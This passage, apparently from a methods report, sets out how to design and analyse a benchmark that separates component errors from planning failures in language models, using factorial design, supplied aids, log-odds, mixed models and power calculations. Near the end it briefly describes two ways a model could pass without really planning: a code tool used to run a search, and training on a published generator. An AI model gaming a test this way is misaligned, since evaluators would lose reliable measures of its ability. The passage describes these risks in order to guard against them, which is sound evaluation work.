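This is a factorial design, which means the study includes every combination of levels, 16 in all. If the long records were also the ones with awkward numbers, the researcher couldn't tell which had caused a drop. The design also uses every answer in the comparisons for all four features. With 20 answers per combination, the study has 320 answers and can compare 160 with 160 for each feature.

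The awkward numbers make the finishing time (now 09:49:01) harder to work out but don't change the plan. Bean and colleagues explain why a test needs such numbers. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions were written with numbers that are easy to work with. A model's results on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

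When a study changes the format, it has to keep everything else the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different wordings of a prompt to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

### Control tasks and supplied components

Each component skill gets a control task on the same record. In other runs of the main task, the researcher supplies the component instead.

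| Skill | Control task | What the researcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Copy out every entry about crates A, B and C | Those entries, repeated after the record |
| Parsing | Rewrite each of those entries as time, crate and support | The arrangement at 09:25 |
| State tracking | Give the arrangement at 09:25 | The arrangement at 09:25 |
| Arithmetic | Give the finishing time for three moves | The finishing time for every number of moves from one to seven |
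| Writing the answer | Put three moves described in words into the required notation | Nothing |

Another condition gives the model the full plan, so it only has to write out the moves and give the finishing time. Any remaining errors can't come from the choice of moves, as in the experiments with supplied plans described earlier.

Repeating the relevant entries in their original format saves the model from searching for them, but it still has to read them and work out where the crates are. The line giving the arrangement removes all three steps. If the repeated entries don't help and the arrangement does, the problem is parsing or state tracking, and the control tasks can show which.

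Except for the full plan, each aid should be word for word the same for both goals in a pair, so that it can't state the solution to either. The list of finishing times runs up to seven moves because stating only that the work takes 21 minutes would reveal that a three-move plan exists. That would help a goal-by-goal planner with A on B on C, where it has a five-move plan, but not with C on A on B, where it already has a three-move plan.

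The main task is run under six conditions: with no aid, with each of the four aids alone (the entries, the arrangement, the times and the plan), and with the first three together. Using all six conditions with each of the 16 versions gives 96 prompts per pair of problems, or 19,200 answers per model for 200 pairs. A smaller study could test the aids only on the prose records with 500 irrelevant entries, or use a random selection of the 96 prompts for each pair.

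### What each explanation predicts

Suppose only one thing is wrong with a model. The table shows how its score on the main task should respond.

| Explanation | Larger numbers | 500 irrelevant entries | Prose instead of a table | Strategy fails | Smallest aid that repairs the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Finishing times |
| Missed entries | Same | Lower | Same | Same | Relevant entries |
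| Misread entries | Same | Same | Different | Same | Arrangement |
| Losing track of the crates | Same | Same | Same | Same | Arrangement |
| Goal-by-goal strategy | Same | Same | Same | Lower | Full plan |
| Errors in writing the answer | Same | Same | Same | Same | None |

The scoring program should mark the moves and the finishing time separately as well as together. An arithmetic error then shows up as a correct plan with the wrong time.

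Real models probably have several weaknesses at once, and these may affect one another. If irrelevant entries lower the score by 5 points on problems where the goal-by-goal strategy works but by 20 on problems where it fails, the longer record may be making the model plan less well. Separate tests of retrieval and planning would miss this kind of interference, which Dai and Fan also found with counting.

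### A worked example

Without help, two hypothetical models, X and Y, each correctly answer 90% of problems where the goal-by-goal strategy works and 60% of problems where it fails. The researcher then gives them the relevant entries, the arrangement and the finishing times.

| | Strategy works | Strategy fails | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no aid | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.79 |
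| Model X, components supplied | 97% | 66% | 31 | 2.81 |
| Model Y, components supplied | 97% | 95% | 2 | 0.53 |

Both models improved with help, so both had been making component errors. Those errors caused nearly all of model Y's original gap. Model X still has a gap of 31 points when it no longer has to find entries, work out the arrangement or add up times, so its remaining difficulty is most likely with choosing moves.

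Component errors could make a model do worse on one of two questions about the same record, even though a misread entry should affect both about equally. The model may have to consider more moves before it finds the plan for A on B on C, and may lose track of the position while doing so. A clear statement of the starting position could prevent that.

Model Y may still be using Gupta and Nau's rule, but its result of 95% shows that it isn't limited to achieving the goal one part at a time.

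### Ceiling effects

The last column of the table uses log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

so 90% becomes ln 9, or 2.20, and 60% becomes ln 1.5, or 0.41. The difference is 1.79. On this scale, model X's gap didn't stay the same. It grew by about 1.02, although in percentage points it hardly moved.

Percentage points and log-odds disagree because a score can't rise above 100%. Going from 90% to 97% removes 70% of the errors, while going from 60% to 66% removes only 15%. The first gain is much larger in log-odds, though it is only one percentage point larger than the second.

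This ceiling can also make a gap appear to narrow. An aid that raises the log-odds of success by 1.28 on every problem would lift 90% accuracy to 97% and 60% to 84%. The gap would fall from 30 points to 13. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that component errors had caused more than half of the original gap, even though the aid helped both kinds of problem equally in log-odds.

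Neither scale is always right. Suppose a model has to get the components right and then, separately, choose the right moves. Its score is the product of the two success rates, so its unaided and aided scores are best compared as a ratio. Model X's unaided score is 93% of its aided score where the strategy works (90/97) and 91% where it fails (60/66). These ratios are nearly equal, as they would be if component errors were about as common in both kinds of problem and did not contribute to the gap. Model Y's ratios are 93% and 63%, so component errors reduced its score by a much larger proportion where the strategy fails.

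The change of 1.02 in model X's log-odds is therefore not a sign that help with the components made its planning worse. The researcher should decide which scale to use before seeing the results, and report percentages as well. Choosing harder problems also helps, because the scales agree more closely when scores are well away from 0% and 100%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the related point that a test is no use for comparing models if it is too easy or too hard.

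### The statistical model

Logistic regression, the standard method for right-or-wrong answers, works in log-odds. For one language model, the researcher could fit

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*F* + β₂*S* + β₃*FS* + β₄*N* + β₅*E* + β₆*T* + *u*

*F* is 1 if the goal-by-goal strategy fails, *S* if the researcher supplies the components, *N* if the numbers are large, *E* if the record has irrelevant entries, and *T* if the record is in prose. Each is 0 otherwise.

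The coefficient of interest is β₃, on the interaction between *F* and *S*. It measures how much the effect of the strategy changes when the researcher supplies the components. Without *N*, *E*, *T* and *u*, the worked example gives β₀ = 2.20, β₁ = −1.79 and β₂ = 1.28 for both models. β₃ is −1.02 for model X, so the gap widens, and +1.26 for model Y, so the gap shrinks. The researcher can add other interactions in the same way, such as *FE* to test whether irrelevant entries do more damage where the strategy fails.

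The last term, *u*, is a random effect for the record. Some records are harder than others for reasons the design doesn't capture, and all the answers about one record share that difficulty. The analysis treats these differences as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates their spread. Without this term, it would treat 96 answers about one record as if they came from 96 different records. Letting the effects of *F* and *S* vary from record to record is also sensible.

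A study of several language models needs a further layer in its statistical analysis. *PowerBench* (2026), which examines whether models refuse certain requests, gives each prompt its own random effect and lets the size of the main effects vary by model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as random but the models as fixed, because the researcher is interested in those particular models. It compares six models and finds that a proper analysis can change which differences in the ranking are believable. It also reports that a first attempt specified the random effects wrongly, so the method needs care.

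The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends considering this family of methods. Its report, which it introduced in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions that the test represents. Researchers studying planning usually want to estimate generalised accuracy, because they aren't interested in crates A, B and C in particular. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider margins of error, because another set of records might have been easier or harder. NIST found that mixed models (those with random effects) often gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions.

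### How many records the study needs

Before running anything, the researcher should work out how many records it would take to detect a difference worth knowing about. Suppose that a model scores 80% on one kind of problem and 70% on another, and that the two groups use unrelated records. The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 294

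The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The 0.75 is the average of the two scores. The study would need 588 records in total.

Pairing reduces this. If both problems in a pair use the same record, a record that is unusually hard lowers both scores, and the difference between them is less noisy. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to one model that answers two matched questions. Here it becomes

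*N* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21 − 2ρ√(0.16 × 0.21)) / 0.1²

where ρ is the correlation between the two answers in a pair.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 582 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 410 |
| 0.5 | 147 | 294 |

The first row differs slightly from 294 because the formulas estimate the noise differently. A researcher can estimate the correlation from a small pilot study.

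Standard software makes it easy to miscalculate how many pairs a study needs. Kotawala describes a tempting shortcut of taking the group size from a calculator for unrelated groups and multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. With scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 pairs for three of the five calculators and formulas he compared, but the correct number is 1,028.

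An interaction usually takes more data to detect than a simple difference, because it compares two gaps and each gap has its own noise. If the four groups of answers were independent, it would take about 41 answers per group to show that a gap had shrunk from 30 points to 2, as it did for model Y, and about 421 per group to show that it had shrunk from 30 to 20 (with scores of 97% and 77%).

Small studies are especially risky when the conclusion is that nothing changed. With 41 answers in each group, model X's gap would grow by 1 point, plus or minus 23. The aids could have closed two-thirds of the gap and still produced that result. The researcher should therefore report the margin of error on the change, not just that the change wasn't significant. These formulas are also rough when scores are close to 100%. A safer method is to simulate many sets of answers from the logistic model, analyse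 each one and count how often the analysis detects the interaction.

### Asking the same question more than once

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a researcher may want to ask each question several times. The extra answers are worth less than new records, because they share a record's difficulty. If the researcher collects *m* answers per record, the number of answers needed goes up by a factor of

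1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar the answers about one record are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five answers per record and an ICC of 0.5, the factor is 3. Each group in the first example would need 882 answers instead of 294, which means about 177 records. Even unlimited repetition could not bring the number below 147.

Even a slight similarity between answers to the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items. With about 133 scores per item, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.066 made them equivalent to about 870 independent scores.

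Repetition helps most when combined with pairing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

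The best balance between adding questions and repeating each one depends on the task. NIST compared two sets of problems on which models averaged about 83%. On questions about a table of penguins, a model tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong, but results varied a good deal from question to question. On questions about logical fallacies, a model's answers to the same question varied more, and results differed less between questions. Adding questions would therefore help most with the penguins, while repeating them would help more with the fallacies. A pilot study of depot records could measure both kinds of variation.

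A few repeats aren't enough to judge any single record. In an audit of the brands that models recommend, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) calculates that five repeats give less than a one-in-four chance of detecting even a large difference within one combination of model and question.

### How the design can fail

If researchers give a model a code tool to do the sums, the model can also use it to write a short search program that finds the shortest plan. The gap would then close because the program had done the planning, and the result would look just like model Y's. A calculator that accepts one sum at a time avoids this problem. Researchers who allow code can record every program the model runs and check which ones perform a search.

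Aids can also give away part of the plan in less obvious ways. In a depot with six crates, a list of "relevant" entries reveals which crates matter, and the researcher may have used the solution to decide that, since a crate that isn't part of the goal can still be in the way. The program should choose entries by a rule that doesn't depend on the solution, such as including every crate still in the depot at 09:25. It should also list the bays in numerical order rather than putting the empty bay the model needs first.

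Every aid lengthens the prompt, so the version without the aid needs neutral text of the same length in the same place, as in Serval's experiment. An extra line will hardly matter in a prompt with 500 irrelevant entries, but it could double the length of one with a three-entry record.

An aid may also help by saving tokens. Suppose a model can write at most 3,000 tokens and needs 2,000 of them to work out where the crates are. If the researcher supplies the arrangement, the model has 3,000 tokens for choosing moves instead of 1,000. Its score may rise even if it never made a mistake about the crates. The limit should be high enough that almost no answer reaches it, and the researcher should report how many tokens each condition used. Running part of the study with two different limits would show whether the gap between conditions depends on the limit.

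Comparisons between models have the same problem, because different companies' reasoning settings aren't equivalent. Katz and colleagues ask researchers to report the full budget, including time, calls to the model, retries and repairs. The right budget depends on the purpose. The International Network notes that identical prompts and settings suit some comparisons, but finding out what a model can do may require the settings that suit it best. Scoring should be the same in either case.

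The last danger is that if the researcher publishes the generator, developers can train models on its output, deliberately or not. Gaere and von Wangenheim's generator produced a million ways of writing a single date without duplicates, yet small models trained on its examples learned to read its dates perfectly. New wording therefore offers little protection. A model trained on thousands of depot problems might learn a rule for A on B on C and close the gap without any general ability to look ahead.

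To help with this, the researcher might keep part of the generator private, such as a version in which no crate may stand on a lighter one, and use it only for testing. A model that does well on the public version and badly on the private one may have learned the public rules. But the private version may simply be harder, so the researcher should also test models released before the generator. If their scores drop by the same amount as the newer model's, practice on the public version doesn't explain the drop.

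### Comparison with published tests

Several published tests contain parts of this design. The table compares five of them.

| Study | Tests component skills separately? | Supplies part of the task? | Compares problems where a simple strategy works and fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaere and von Wangenheim | Yes, parsing and addition | No | No |
| Sinha and colleagues | Yes, lookup and addition | Yes, the plan | No |
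| Huang and colleagues | Partly, through eight kinds of question | Yes, a list of possible facts | No |
| Bohnet and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | No, but a judge labels the errors | Yes, the earlier steps | No |

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing planning in practical work. It has 4,209 cases in which a model must choose software tools to carry out a request. In some cases the model writes a whole plan in advance, and in others it sees the steps so far and their results, then chooses the next one to three steps. All 12 models did better when shown the earlier steps. This is consistent with a weakness in long-range planning, but the shorter task also requires less writing and gives fewer opportunities for error.

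They also added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's success rate fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps. This looks like the effect of the 500 irrelevant entries in the depot, except that entries about tea breaks leave the legal moves unchanged, while each extra tool gives the model another possible action. The drop could therefore come from the extra reading or from the extra choices. Listing the extra tools but marking them as unavailable would add the reading without the choices.

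To diagnose failures, Sun and colleagues had a language model sort them into six categories, such as violated constraints, faulty logic and misuse of tools. These categories describe faults in a plan, and the same fault can have different causes. For example, a model that overlooked a constraint may produce the same plan as one that read it but failed to plan around it. Repeating the constraint directly before the question would help to tell these two causes apart. Katz and colleagues also consider language models unreliable judges of plans, but a program often can't check plans for everyday requests, which is one reason to use artificial depots as well.

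### Current guidance

Official guidance on evaluation now supports much of this approach. In guidance published in July 2026, the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately, or at least to keep them from distorting the result. It also advises them to use a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough questions, and to consider whether a model has trained on the test's contents or format.

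That advice builds on draft guidance from NIST, which asked for comments until the end of March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results.

The International Network's document is for people who use existing tests, and it explicitly leaves out how to build new ones and how to interpret the results. A researcher who builds a depot generator therefore has to justify how they match the problems, which aids they choose and what scale they use to measure the gap, and should do so in writing before testing any models.
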